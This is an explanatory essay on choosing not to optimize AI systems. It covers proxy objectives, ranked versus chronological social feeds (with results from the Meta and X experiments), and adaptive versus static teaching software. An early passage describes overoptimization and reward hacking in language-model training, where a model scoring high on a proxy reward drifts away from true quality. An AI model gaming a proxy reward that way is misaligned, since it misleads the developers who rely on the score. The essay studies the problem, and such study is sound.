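# Declining to optimize as a design choice in deployed AI systems

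## What it means to leave optimization out of an AI system

In computing, optimization means searching for the option that scores highest on some measure. Much everyday AI relies on it. Social media apps predict which posts each user will react to and show those first. Some teaching software chooses a student's next exercise based on their previous answers. Companies train chatbots towards replies that human raters score highly. For each of these systems, people had to choose the measure and how strongly to optimize for it.

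Developers can choose not to optimize a system. Some social networks list posts newest first. Some teaching programs give a whole class the same exercises in the same order. Makers of medical AI usually freeze a model before they sell it, even though it could keep learning from new patients. Choosing not to optimize tends to sacrifice something easy to measure, such as clicks or test scores, for something harder to measure, such as trust or predictability.

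### The basic terms

The maker of a recipe app may want people to cook dinners they enjoy. The company can't observe those dinners, so the app ranks recipes by their predicted number of taps. Taps are the system's *objective*, the quantity its builder sets it to maximize. They are also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the builder wants. Taps are one kind of *engagement*, which means what users do on a platform, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. If the app uses each person's past taps to order the recipes differently for that person, this is *personalization*, which means changing what a system shows or does according to data about the individual user.

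At first the proxy works well enough. People tap on food they would like to eat, and the dull recipes sink. As the system optimizes harder for taps, the top of the list fills up with recipes that get them for other reasons, such as a beautiful photograph of a cake that almost nobody will bake. *Overoptimization* means pushing a proxy so far that the goal behind it stops improving or gets worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes both outcomes in the training of language models. Performance may level off, or, in the stricter sense of overoptimization, each further gain on the proxy may lower the true reward. The change is easy to miss because it comes late. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy score goes together with real quality early in training, and superficial features start to dominate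 the score only later.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with numbers small enough to check by hand. The example concerns a text generator with three possible outputs, but the numbers also fit three recipes. The proxy in the last column is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times the appeal of the photograph.

| Recipe | How often the app shows it with no ranking | True quality | Appeal of the photograph | Proxy score |
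|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A and B make up nearly everything the app would normally show, and the proxy ranks them correctly, so a builder who checked it against ordinary traffic would conclude that it works. But an app that always shows the top scorer shows C, the worst of the three recipes, and quality drops to 0.4. With no ranking at all, average quality would have been about 0.74, which is clearly better. An app that used the proxy but refused to show very rare recipes would have done better still, showing A at 0.9, so a builder who decides to limit optimization also has to decide how much.

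### Five places to hold back

A builder can make this decision at five points in a system.

| Place | With optimization | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering of items | A *ranked feed*: a model predicts what each user will engage with, orders the posts accordingly and often picks them too | A *chronological feed*: posts from accounts the user follows, newest first |
| Adaptation to the individual | *Adaptive* teaching software picks the next exercise from the student's answers | *Static* software gives all students the same sequence |
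| Strength of pursuit | The system goes for the highest score it can reach | A *capped objective*: the builder limits how far, or how hard, the system pursues the score |
| Signals in training | Any measurement that improves the score goes into training | The builder keeps certain signals out, such as time spent |
| Change after release | The model goes on learning from use | A *locked model*: nothing changes unless the makers issue a new version |

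Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independent servers, sorts all its feeds except the "explore" feed by time, and its users often describe this as "not using an algorithm", according to *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025). Sorting by date is also an algorithm, but Mastodon leaves out the prediction of what each person will engage with.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) offers a modest example of leaving out adaptation to the individual. The company announced plans to test advertisements in its chatbot and promised that users could turn personalization off. Each user can therefore decide whether to go without it, whereas static teaching software omits adaptation for the whole class.

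Developers routinely limit how strongly they optimize chatbots during training, though users never see these limits. In the usual method, the model writes responses and a second model, trained on human preferences, scores them. Developers then adjust the first model to score higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the *KL penalty* that developers add to this training, which grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a reference model. Aouad and colleagues call a limit on that distance the consensus recipe against overoptimization.

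In the same announcement, OpenAI writes, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This is a promise about the company's goal. It does not list the training data, and training on a signal such as user approval could still increase time spent without anyone intending it.

Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a locked model. Its makers did update it, but under a plan that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized along with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the plan specified which kinds of change they could make and how to test them, and that the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the old one.

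The word "locked" comes from medical regulation, where its meaning is slightly narrower. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. Most chatbots would fail the first half of that definition even if their makers never changed them again, because they choose their words partly at random. Only the second half matters for judging whether a builder has held back. The FDA also describes a spectrum from locked to continuously learning, and the other four places have intermediate settings too. A system can also hold back in one place and not in another, as when a chronological feed carries personalized advertisements.

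### What does not count as declining

A builder declines an optimization only if they could have added it. A social network that listed posts by time before anyone there had built a ranking model was just doing the simple thing. The same feed on Instagram today does count as declining, because the company runs one of the most elaborate ranking systems in the world. Medical AI also meets this condition. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning models can learn and adapt over time, yet manufacturers generally lock them once a regulator has authorized them. By June 2026 the FDA had cleared or authorized more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning.

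Not all of those choices are entirely free, however. According to the FDA paper, changes beyond the original authorization would probably need a new review, which a manufacturer avoids by leaving its model alone. Instagram had even less choice about its new option for American teenagers. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that they will be able to switch off recommendations from December 2026 and see only the accounts they follow, in order of posting. Instagram's owner, Meta, agreed to this as part of an $18 billion settlement with state attorneys general. Mastodon's builders chose the same ordering without being pushed by a court case. The reason for declining to optimize strongly affects how long the choice is likely to last.

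Removing a feature also differs from removing optimization. The Meta settlement terms listed by the California Attorney General's Office include a ban on showing under-18s the number of likes on a post, a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic procedures, and the option of a non-personalized feed. Banning the filters removes a feature, while the non-personalized option still gives teenagers a feed, but without the targeting. The distinction can be narrow. Hiding like counts removes a feature, but if Meta also stopped using likes to rank posts, it would be withholding a signal from its ranking system.

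Confusing leaving optimization out with choosing a better objective causes the most trouble. Alongside its promise about time spent, OpenAI states that ChatGPT's answers "are optimized based on what's most helpful to you". Dropping time spent as a goal is restraint, but replacing it with helpfulness only changes the target of optimization. Helpfulness may well be a much better target, but no one can measure it directly, so optimizing for it requires a proxy, which can go wrong in the same way as time spent.

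In the recipe example, if the weight on true quality rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the weight on the photograph falls to match, recipe A beats C by 0.69 to 0.58. The better objective solves the problem without limiting optimization. But the maker cannot see true quality, so they cannot know that 0.7 is safe and 0.6 is not. A limit on optimization is a precaution for someone in that position. It reduces the damage from a bad proxy, but gives up some of the benefit of a good one.

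Feeds designed to improve users' wellbeing are borderline cases, but some clearly still optimize. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. A model still scores every post and puts the highest-scoring ones first, so the system optimizes for a different objective.

Meta's treatment of certain posts is harder to classify. Gizmodo reported in 2026 that the company was testing ways to stop teenagers from seeing too many posts in one go about nutrition, weightlifting or coping with anxiety. Meta's view was that such posts can help but should be mixed with other material. The feed is still ranked and personalized. The limit could be seen as a small new objective, variety, added to the existing one, or as a cap on how much the ranking model can use posts on these topics to increase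 engagement.

A useful test is whether the change gives the system something new to search for. A wellbeing score would, because the model would then look for posts that score well on it, including posts that do so for bad reasons, whereas a simple ceiling on repeated posts would not. Meta's limit therefore counts as declining to optimize if it works as a ceiling, though only in a very small part of a system that otherwise optimizes as much as before. It doesn't count if Meta enforces it through a score for variety, and an outsider looking at the feed might not be able to tell which of the two Meta had built.

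### Four questions to ask of every case

For each qualifying case, we need to find out what the choice protected, what was given up, whether users preferred the choice, and whether it lasted.

Whether a design benefits users, whether they prefer it and whether it lasts are separate questions. One participant in *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* loved the chronological order because nobody manipulates it and it shows what she missed while she was away, but another missed having the most relevant posts at the top. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans favoured chronological feeds over algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, while the heaviest users of social media preferred algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. Popularity in surveys does not guarantee that a design will last. Chronological feeds were once the default on social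 media, but personalized ones later replaced them, as Yildirim (2026) recounts in *Instagram Exec Thinks People Don't Actually Want A Chronological Feed*.

### How to read the experiments

The best evidence on drawbacks and benefits comes from randomized experiments, in which researchers assign people at random to one version of a system or another and later compare the averages of the two groups. Random assignment matters because people who choose a version for themselves differ from those who don't. If light users of social media switch to a chronological feed and heavy users don't, people with chronological feeds will spend less time online on average, even if the feed has no effect. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version they use, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the version.

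Experiments measure different things, from test scores to mood, and researchers often report the results in a common unit, the *standard deviation* (SD), which measures how widely individual results spread around their average. Researchers divide the difference between the two group averages by the SD to get the size of the effect. Suppose test scores have an SD of 100 points, and students average 510 with adaptive software and 500 with static software. The effect is 0.1 SD, which is small relative to the differences between students. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the average student in the adaptive group scored higher than about 54% of the static group, where 50% would mean no effect.

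The effect is not necessarily disappointing. Under an old rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, traces those cut-offs to social psychology experiments from more than fifty years ago, mostly on American students in higher education. It contrasts them with work by the education researcher Matthew Kraft, who found a median effect of only 0.10 SD in randomized trials of education programmes in high-income countries. Kraft counts effects below 0.05 SD as small and those above 0.20 as large. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of the effects in such trials were below 0.05 SD.

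These benchmarks come from standardized tests of school achievement, and there is no good reason to expect them to apply to the mood or political views of people on social media. Even among tests, the unit can mislead, because a 10-point gain is 0.1 SD in a mixed group with a standard deviation of 100 points but 0.2 SD in a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 50. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, also asks readers to weigh an effect against what the programme costs and how far it can spread. This is relevant to software because a builder can change the order of a feed for millions of people at once, so an effect of 0.05 SD may deserve more attention than a much larger one from a tutoring scheme in a dozen schools.

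## Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one

Some of the largest experiments on leaving out optimization involve social media feeds. Researchers have moved thousands of people off ranked feeds and, in one case, also moved people onto one. The results are easier to interpret if you know what a ranked feed does and which decisions a builder still has to make without ranking.

### How a ranked feed orders posts

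A ranked feed starts from a pool of candidate posts. X, formerly Twitter, draws them from accounts the user follows and from a search through everyone else's posts for ones the user may engage with. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates the probability that the user will like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by total.

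Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, explains this formula in *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) and notes that most major platforms use this kind of algorithm. The model learns the probabilities from data, but the company chooses the weights, such as how much a reply counts compared with a like.

Suppose Maya opens her app at noon and it has three posts it could show her. The company weights a like at 1, a repost at 2, a reply at 10 and a tap on "not interested" at −50. These numbers are invented.

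| Post | Posted at | Like | Repost | Reply | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10:00 | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.45 |
| The local paper's report on a bus strike | 11:50 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.14 |
| A stranger's rant about cyclists | 03:00 | 10% | 5% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.70 |

For the rant, the sum is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.70. Most of that comes from the 8% chance that Maya will reply, and a furious reply counts the same as a friendly one. The ranked feed shows her the rant, then the photo, then the bus strike.

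A chronological feed puts the post about the bus strike first and the photo second. The rant disappears because Maya doesn't follow its author, and if she did, it would come last. Switching to time order therefore usually both reorders the posts from accounts people follow and removes posts from accounts they don't.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. If the company cuts the weight on replies from 10 to 3, the photo from Maya's friend ranks first with a score of 0.31, ahead of the rant at 0.14 and the bus strike at 0.07. Twitter published its real weights in 2023, which no major platform had done before, and they included a heavy penalty for posts that a user was likely to reject. According to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the company published the weights again in August 2026 as part of a much larger code release.

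In 2023 Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four. If the local paper in the example were a subscriber, a factor of four would raise its report's score from 0.14 to 0.56, above the photo's. Narayanan warns that this does not mean the posts get two to four times as many readers, because reach depends on a feedback loop between users' reactions and the algorithm.

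### Choices that time order leaves open

A chronological feed sorts posts by time, but the builder still has to decide which posts to include. The obvious choice is posts from accounts the user follows, which is how Instagram's new option for American teenagers works. The choice is less obvious on Facebook, where people also join groups and follow pages. An expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* asks readers to imagine seeing every post from every group they belong to and every comment by every friend, in chronological order. Facebook accumulated all this material on the assumption that a ranking model would hide most of it.

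Deciding whether to keep reposts is harder. Around the 2020 US election, researchers removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an article from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, reports that these users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news as a result. The lead researcher, Andrew Guess, explained that more reshared material comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so a builder who drops reposts to stop rumours will lose more good reporting than bad.

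A feed can switch to chronological order without changing how it handles adverts. X's code adds adverts through a separate module, so a company could sort every ordinary post by time and still personalize the adverts between them.

Removing the ranking also makes moderation harder. Narayanan points out that platforms increasingly handle borderline posts by quietly ranking them lower instead of deleting them. A chronological feed has no ranking, so the builder can only show a borderline post or possible spam in its normal place or hide it. A company that switches to chronological order without revising its moderation rules therefore loosens them, perhaps without noticing.

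### Switching the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

The first large test also took place around the 2020 election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had agreed to take part, from October to December. They randomly assigned some users to chronological feeds and left the rest on the platforms' usual ranking. Employees of Meta, which owns both platforms, worked on the project, but Princeton SPIA reports that the company could not censor the findings and that the academic lead authors had the final say on the text.

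People with chronological feeds were less active and spent substantially less time on both platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a review of ranking methods, gives the average fall in time spent over the three months as 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* puts the fall at 73% a day, which is hard to believe. The review also cites a group of users whom Twitter had kept on chronological feeds since 2016, who saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

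The chronological feeds had mixed effects on what people saw. On both platforms, they contained more political material and more material from untrustworthy sources. This may be partly because the feeds no longer downranked such material, although the experiment did not isolate that effect. On Facebook, people also saw fewer uncivil posts and fewer slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

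After three months, the researchers found no significant effect on issue polarization (how far apart people stand on policy), affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own side than the other), or political knowledge.

The experiment can't rule out an effect of ranking on political views, because it changed the feeds of only a sample of users while nearly everyone else stayed on ranked feeds. Politicians, newspapers and ordinary users went on writing posts that would do well in the ranking, and those posts also appeared in the chronological feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter, makes this objection. Its participants rated their feelings after reading individual posts. Posts selected by the ranking left them with a worse view of their political opponents, and a better one of their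 own side, than posts from a chronological feed did. It is unclear whether these reactions last.

The people in the Meta experiment had been using ranked feeds before it began, so the researchers could observe the effects of removing ranking but not of introducing it to people who had never had it.

### Switching it on and off on X

In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked tab called "For you" and a chronological tab called "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the tabs for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed surveys before and after the experiment.

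Before the study, 3,759 participants (76%) had used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 1,206 (24%) had used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm off for the first group and on for the second.

X was not involved in the study, so the researchers could not lock anyone into a feed. They paid participants to stay on the assigned tab and sent two reminders. About 85% of participants said they had kept to it always or most of the time. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded their setting, and 89% of those were on the assigned tab. The main results compare everyone by assigned feed, including people who used the other one, which probably makes the effects look slightly smaller than they were.

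Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 SD. It also moved political opinions 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. People who switched to the ranked feed gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. They were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and their views on the war in Ukraine moved closer to the Kremlin's.

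Switching the ranked feed off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Engagement fell by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance. This part of the study had three times as many people as the part that switched the feed on, so a shift as large as the one found there would probably have shown up. Neither switch changed which party people identified with, how they felt about the other side or how satisfied they were with their lives.

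The averages for the four groups show the pattern well.

| Feed before the study | Assigned feed | Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | Held anti-Zelensky views | Followed a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological | Ranked | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Ranked | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

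People who used the chronological feed throughout differed from everyone else. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, people new to it were roughly where its regular users already were, or a little beyond, while regular users who spent seven weeks without it barely changed. This comparison is only suggestive because people had chosen their original feeds themselves, and the study randomly assigned only the feed they used while it ran.

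An effect of 0.12 SD is small for any one person, but X has many users. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, estimates that about 54 million American adults use it. Gauthier and colleagues found the shift mainly among Republicans and independents, though they caution that their sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

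### Why switching off did not undo the effect

The browser extension also saved the first 100 posts that each user would see under each setting. Posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feeds and 11% of the ranked ones. Political activists had a larger share of the ranked feeds (27%, compared with 22% of the chronological ones), as did entertainment accounts (52%, compared with 42%). The ranked feeds contained more conservative and more liberal posts, but the increase was larger for conservative posts.

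People who switched to the ranked feed therefore came across conservative activists they had not been following, and some started to follow them. Those follows still affect what users see when they return to the chronological feed. After seven weeks, posts by conservative accounts made up 9 percentage points more of these users' chronological feeds than among people who had never switched, an increase of 60%.

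Switching off the ranking did so little because a chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts a user follows. If someone has spent years on a ranked feed, the ranking helped shape that list. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in the kinds of accounts people followed after they moved to the chronological feed, so people who had followed activists continued to see their posts.

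Gauthier and colleagues have good evidence that the feed changes whom people follow, since they assigned the feeds at random. They have less evidence that the new follows keep opinions from changing. The two starting groups may also respond differently because they contain different people. Users had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were older and better educated on average, and more of them used X for serious news. The researchers reweighted the data to make the groups match on such characteristics and got similar results, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish for control.

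The X results change how we should read the null result from Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues moved people off ranked feeds that had already had time to influence whom they followed, so their finding is equally compatible with the ranking having affected opinions earlier or never having done so. Nobody has published an experiment on Meta's platforms that introduces the ranking to people who have never used it. The ranking's influence on whom people follow may also be weaker on Facebook, where many connections are between people who know each other offline. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the two sets of findings complement each other, and attributed the difference to the platforms themselves.

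It therefore matters when a builder introduces a chronological feed. On a network like Mastodon, which has sorted its main feeds by time from the start, people choose whom to follow without a ranking model's suggestions. If a company adds a chronological option after ten years of ranking, the posts appear in time order but come from a list of accounts that the ranking influenced. The company could invite users to review the accounts they follow when they switch, or mark the ones they first found through recommendations. Neither experiment tested measures like these.

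### The bias of time order

A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, though it can seem neutral because nobody at the company decides which posts deserve attention. Suppose Maya follows ten accounts that post once a day and one that posts 30 times a day. The busy account fills 30 of the 40 places in her daily feed, however little she cares about it. It is also likely to be at the top whenever she opens the app.

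A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, so once people understand this, they have a reason to post as much as possible to stay near the top. People who post less can either accept that their posts will sink within the hour or start posting more. A ranked feed can discourage this by lowering the scores of accounts that post too much. The expert who imagined an unranked Facebook feed in Tech Policy Press complained that it would have no such penalty for hyperactive attention seekers.

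In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) estimated how much posting more often increases an account's visibility on a ranked feed. They fitted a mathematical model to five years of retweets of politicians and news outlets on Italian Twitter. One parameter sets how strongly an account's visibility depends on how much it posts. Under Twitter's ranking, accounts that posted more were more visible, but less than proportionally. To model a chronological feed, the researchers made visibility proportional to the amount posted, as sorting by time implies.

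When a simulation switched all users to a chronological feed, retweets fell by an average of about 1.5 per user per month. In every run, users' attention spread more evenly over the accounts they already retweeted, and the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlapped more.

In the model, switching to a chronological feed had two opposing effects. It gave an advantage to accounts that post often, which concentrated attention, but it also ended Twitter's ranking, which had steered people towards accounts that were popular with similar users. Ending the ranking had the larger effect, so attention spread more widely overall. The advantage for frequent posters was still a drawback, since engagement and the diversity of attention both rose when the researchers kept the ranking but made posting frequency matter less.

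The simulation has two important limits. It matched the real differences between months fairly closely for retweets and for the spread of attention, but less closely for the overlap between audiences. It also took the number of posts by each politician and outlet from the historical record. Because no account could respond to the new feed by posting more, the simulation cannot test for flooding.

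In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network of 500 users. A language model played each user, guided by a profile based on a real respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Each user's timeline held ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't follow.

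Even this simple network became very unequal. Larooij and Törnberg measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It reached 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. When they chose the strangers' posts by time instead of popularity, the figures fell to 0.51 and 0.73. The most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. Of the six reforms they tried, this one reduced inequality the most, because popular posts no longer gained extra visibility.

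Two other problems did not improve. The simulated users still followed mostly people from their own party, and the link between having extreme views and attracting followers and reposts, which had been weak, became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are unfiltered, but they did not test this.

The simulation's result on inequality offers limited reassurance about real networks. The program chose whose turn it was at random, so no user could get ahead by posting more often than everyone else. A chronological feed divides attention according to how much people post, so attention will be fairly equal if everyone posts about equally often. On a real network, a few accounts post constantly and most people rarely post.

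Time order also affected political division differently in the two simulations, reducing it on the simulated Italian Twitter and leaving it unchanged in the network of language models. These results may not conflict, because Pisani and colleagues measured how attention moved among existing ties between users and accounts, while Larooij and Törnberg measured which ties people formed. Time order could well mix audiences a little more without changing whom people want to follow.

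There seems to be no field experiment on flooding so far, so the real-world evidence is indirect. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, news organizations' share of the chronological feed was more than twice their share of the ranked one. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an earlier audit of Twitter, found that participants loaded about 700 fewer posts when they used the chronological timeline but saw about 30 more with links to news. Chronological order should favour news outlets because they publish all day. But X's ranking also seems to push news down for other reasons, and neither study separates the two explanations.

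A builder can limit flooding without restoring a ranking model. The feed could show at most three posts an hour from any one account, or collapse any posts beyond that into a single line that the user can open. A limit like this adds no new objective for the system to optimize, so the feed would still count as unoptimized.

### What the chronological feed protected and what it cost

The clearest drawback was lower engagement, but the size of the drop varied widely between platforms and probably also with the length of the test. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes an internal Facebook experiment with a partly chronological feed. Time spent was down by only 3% after ten days, but it was still falling when the experiment ended. A company that runs a two-week trial may therefore greatly underestimate the loss over a year.

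The loss falls mainly on the company, whose advertising revenue depends on the time people spend on the platform. It is much less certain that users lose anything by spending less time there. On X, neither switch had a significant effect on users' wellbeing. The increase in untrustworthy material on Facebook and Instagram is a more serious problem for users, and better moderation might reduce it.

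In return, people on Facebook saw less abuse, and people on X saw more journalism and fewer posts by political activists. X users who stayed on the chronological feed also avoided a shift in their political opinions that they had not asked for. Quattrociocchi regards that shift as a by-product of ranking for attention. He argues that the most engaging political posts in America in 2023 happened to be conservative, and that the same method could favour other views in another country. If so, a company could change its users' politics without intending to, and might not be able to predict the direction. A chronological feed avoids that risk for people who start on one. About three-quarters of the participants were already on X's ranked feed. Those who left it saw more news, but their opinions did not change.

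## Teaching software that does not adapt to the student

People who moved to chronological feeds spent less time on social media, but it was hard to tell whether they were worse off. Any loss from leaving out optimization is easier to see in teaching software, because students can take an exam without the software's help. Several research teams have given some students adaptive software and others a fixed sequence of exercises, then compared their scores.

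### How adaptive software chooses an exercise

Adaptive teaching software estimates a student's ability from past answers and uses the estimate to predict how likely the student is to solve each available exercise. It then picks an exercise whose predicted chance of success is close to a target, and revises the estimate after each answer. The target is a compromise, since students get bored when exercises are too easy and frustrated when they are too hard.

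Suppose Leo is starting a unit on fractions. His program assumes that he is either ready for the unit or has gaps from earlier years. It has no information about him yet, so it gives each possibility a probability of 50%. It aims for exercises that he has a 65% chance of solving. These numbers are invented. The last two columns show the program's predictions after Leo has tried the medium exercise.

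| Exercise | Chance of success if he is ready | Chance if he has gaps | Prediction at the start | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 70% | 83% | 87% | 74% |
| Medium | 90% | 40% | 65% | 75% | 47% |
| Hard | 80% | 20% | 50% | 62% | 29% |

At the start, the medium exercise matches the target exactly, so the program gives it to Leo. Suppose he solves it. Out of 100 students like him, 50 would be ready, and 45 of those would solve the exercise. The other 50 would have gaps, and 20 of those would solve it too. So 45 of the 65 who solve it are ready, and the program raises its estimate that Leo is ready from 50% to 69%. The hard exercise is now closest to the target, so the program gives him that next.

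If Leo gets the medium exercise wrong, the same reasoning gives 5 ready students out of 35, or 14%, and the program moves him down to the easy exercise. A wrong answer shifts the estimate further than a right one here, because ready students rarely fail. One careless mistake could send a well-prepared student back to exercises he doesn't need, at least for a while.

Real programs have many more exercises and usually account for students learning as they practise. The builder still chooses the target and estimates the difficulty, and both the choice and the estimates can be wrong.

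### What a fixed sequence keeps

A static program usually runs from easy to hard, and the whole class follows it together. The teacher therefore knows that everyone has tried exercise 7 and can go through it on the board, and students can help each other with it. Everyone also covers the material for their grade. An adaptive program that sends a student back to earlier topics leaves less time for this year's fractions, though that may still be the right decision if the student can't follow them without the earlier topics.

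The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes a large trial of college courseware in which the software worked better when instructors used the same language as the program and spent class time on topics that students had found difficult. A fixed sequence makes it easy to coordinate class with the software in this way. But adaptive programs also send teachers reports on each student, so a teacher who reads them can do much the same. A fixed sequence probably helps most where teachers have no time to read reports.

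### Trials before chatbots

*The effect of adaptive versus static practicing on student learning* (Van Klaveren et al., 2017) reports a large randomized trial in Dutch secondary schools that compared an adaptive practice program with a static one. Students using the adaptive program got harder exercises, practised for longer and answered fewer questions correctly. On average, their test scores were no better. Higher-ability students scored 0.08 SD higher with the static program.

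This result is a little surprising, because the extra practice and harder exercises should have helped the stronger students. Van Klaveren and colleagues describe the static exercises as test preparation. Strong students using the adaptive program may have moved on to difficult material that was not on the test, while those using the static program kept practising material that was. The adaptive students may therefore have learned something that the test did not measure. Students in many classrooms also used the software only modestly, which makes any difference between the two versions harder to detect.

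de Barros and Ganimian (2021), in *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning?*, studied 1,528 students in grades 6 to 8 at 15 public schools in Rajasthan, India. All of them used Mindspark, a mathematics program that starts with a diagnostic test and then adjusts the topic and difficulty of its exercises. For nine months, one group could work at whatever grade level the test suggested, and the other could see only material for the grade in which they were enrolled.

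The second group's software still adapted within the grade, so a student who struggled with fractions could slow down and review them. But it would not send her back to basic number sense, which she might have needed first. The trial therefore measured the benefit of moving students between grade levels, and the benefit over a completely fixed sequence could be larger.

The diagnostic test placed the average sixth grader two grades behind in mathematics, and the average eighth grader two and a half. Even so, the group with full adaptation scored only 0.05 SD higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.13 SD, so a large average benefit is unlikely.

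However, students who had started in the bottom quarter of their grade gained 0.22 SD. If only they had benefited, the average gain would have been a quarter of that, or about 0.055 SD, which is very close to the actual average. A builder who looked only at the average would conclude that students lost almost nothing by using the grade-level version, and would miss a large loss for the students who were furthest behind.

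Two features of the trial limit how widely the result applies. Only 71% of the students took the final test, although the share was similar in both groups. The schools also select their students through an entrance exam, so ordinary public schools may have more students who are far behind.

In the largest of the older trials, the Gates Foundation paid 14 colleges to try several adaptive products between 2013 and 2015, with almost 20,000 students and 300 instructors. According to The Hechinger Report, the research institute SRI International found that in most cases students did not get higher grades and were no more likely to pass. But most of the comparisons were with traditional face-to-face classes, which differ from adaptive software in many other ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of adaptation. SRI also had to discard much of the data because the groups were not comparable. For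 example, spring classes contain more struggling students because those who fail an introductory course in the autumn often retake it in the spring.

*Testing the Effects of Adaptive Learning Courseware on Student Performance*, by Eau, Hoodin and Musaddiq, describes a smaller college experiment that compared adaptive and static versions of a McGraw Hill program. The experiment covered nine sections of an introductory economics course, all taught by the same instructor over three terms in 2018, with a combined enrolment of 1,330. Five sections used the adaptive version for their pre-lecture homework, and four used the static version. The adaptive version asked students how confident they were in each answer, and gave them explanations and similar questions if they were wrong or unsure.

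Here the students who already knew the most economics benefited most, especially women, which is the reverse of the pattern in India. This may be because Mindspark could take students back several years to material they had missed, while the economics program mainly gave students more practice on the current topic. A student who lacks the groundwork may get little from another question about monetary policy. This explanation is only a guess, and nine sections are a small sample, since the researchers randomized whole sections rather than individual students.

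### Adapting when students practise

Software can also adapt when students practice without changing what they practice. People remember facts better if they spread their practice over time, but the ideal gap depends on how well they already know each fact. Mettler, Massey and Kellman (2016), in *A Comparison of Adaptive and Fixed Schedules of Practice*, tested an algorithm that sets the gap from the learner's accuracy and speed. After each answer, it updates a priority score for every item and presents the item with the highest score next. An item returns later after a quick correct answer and sooner after a slow or wrong one. The aim is to ask again when recalling the answer is difficult but still possible.

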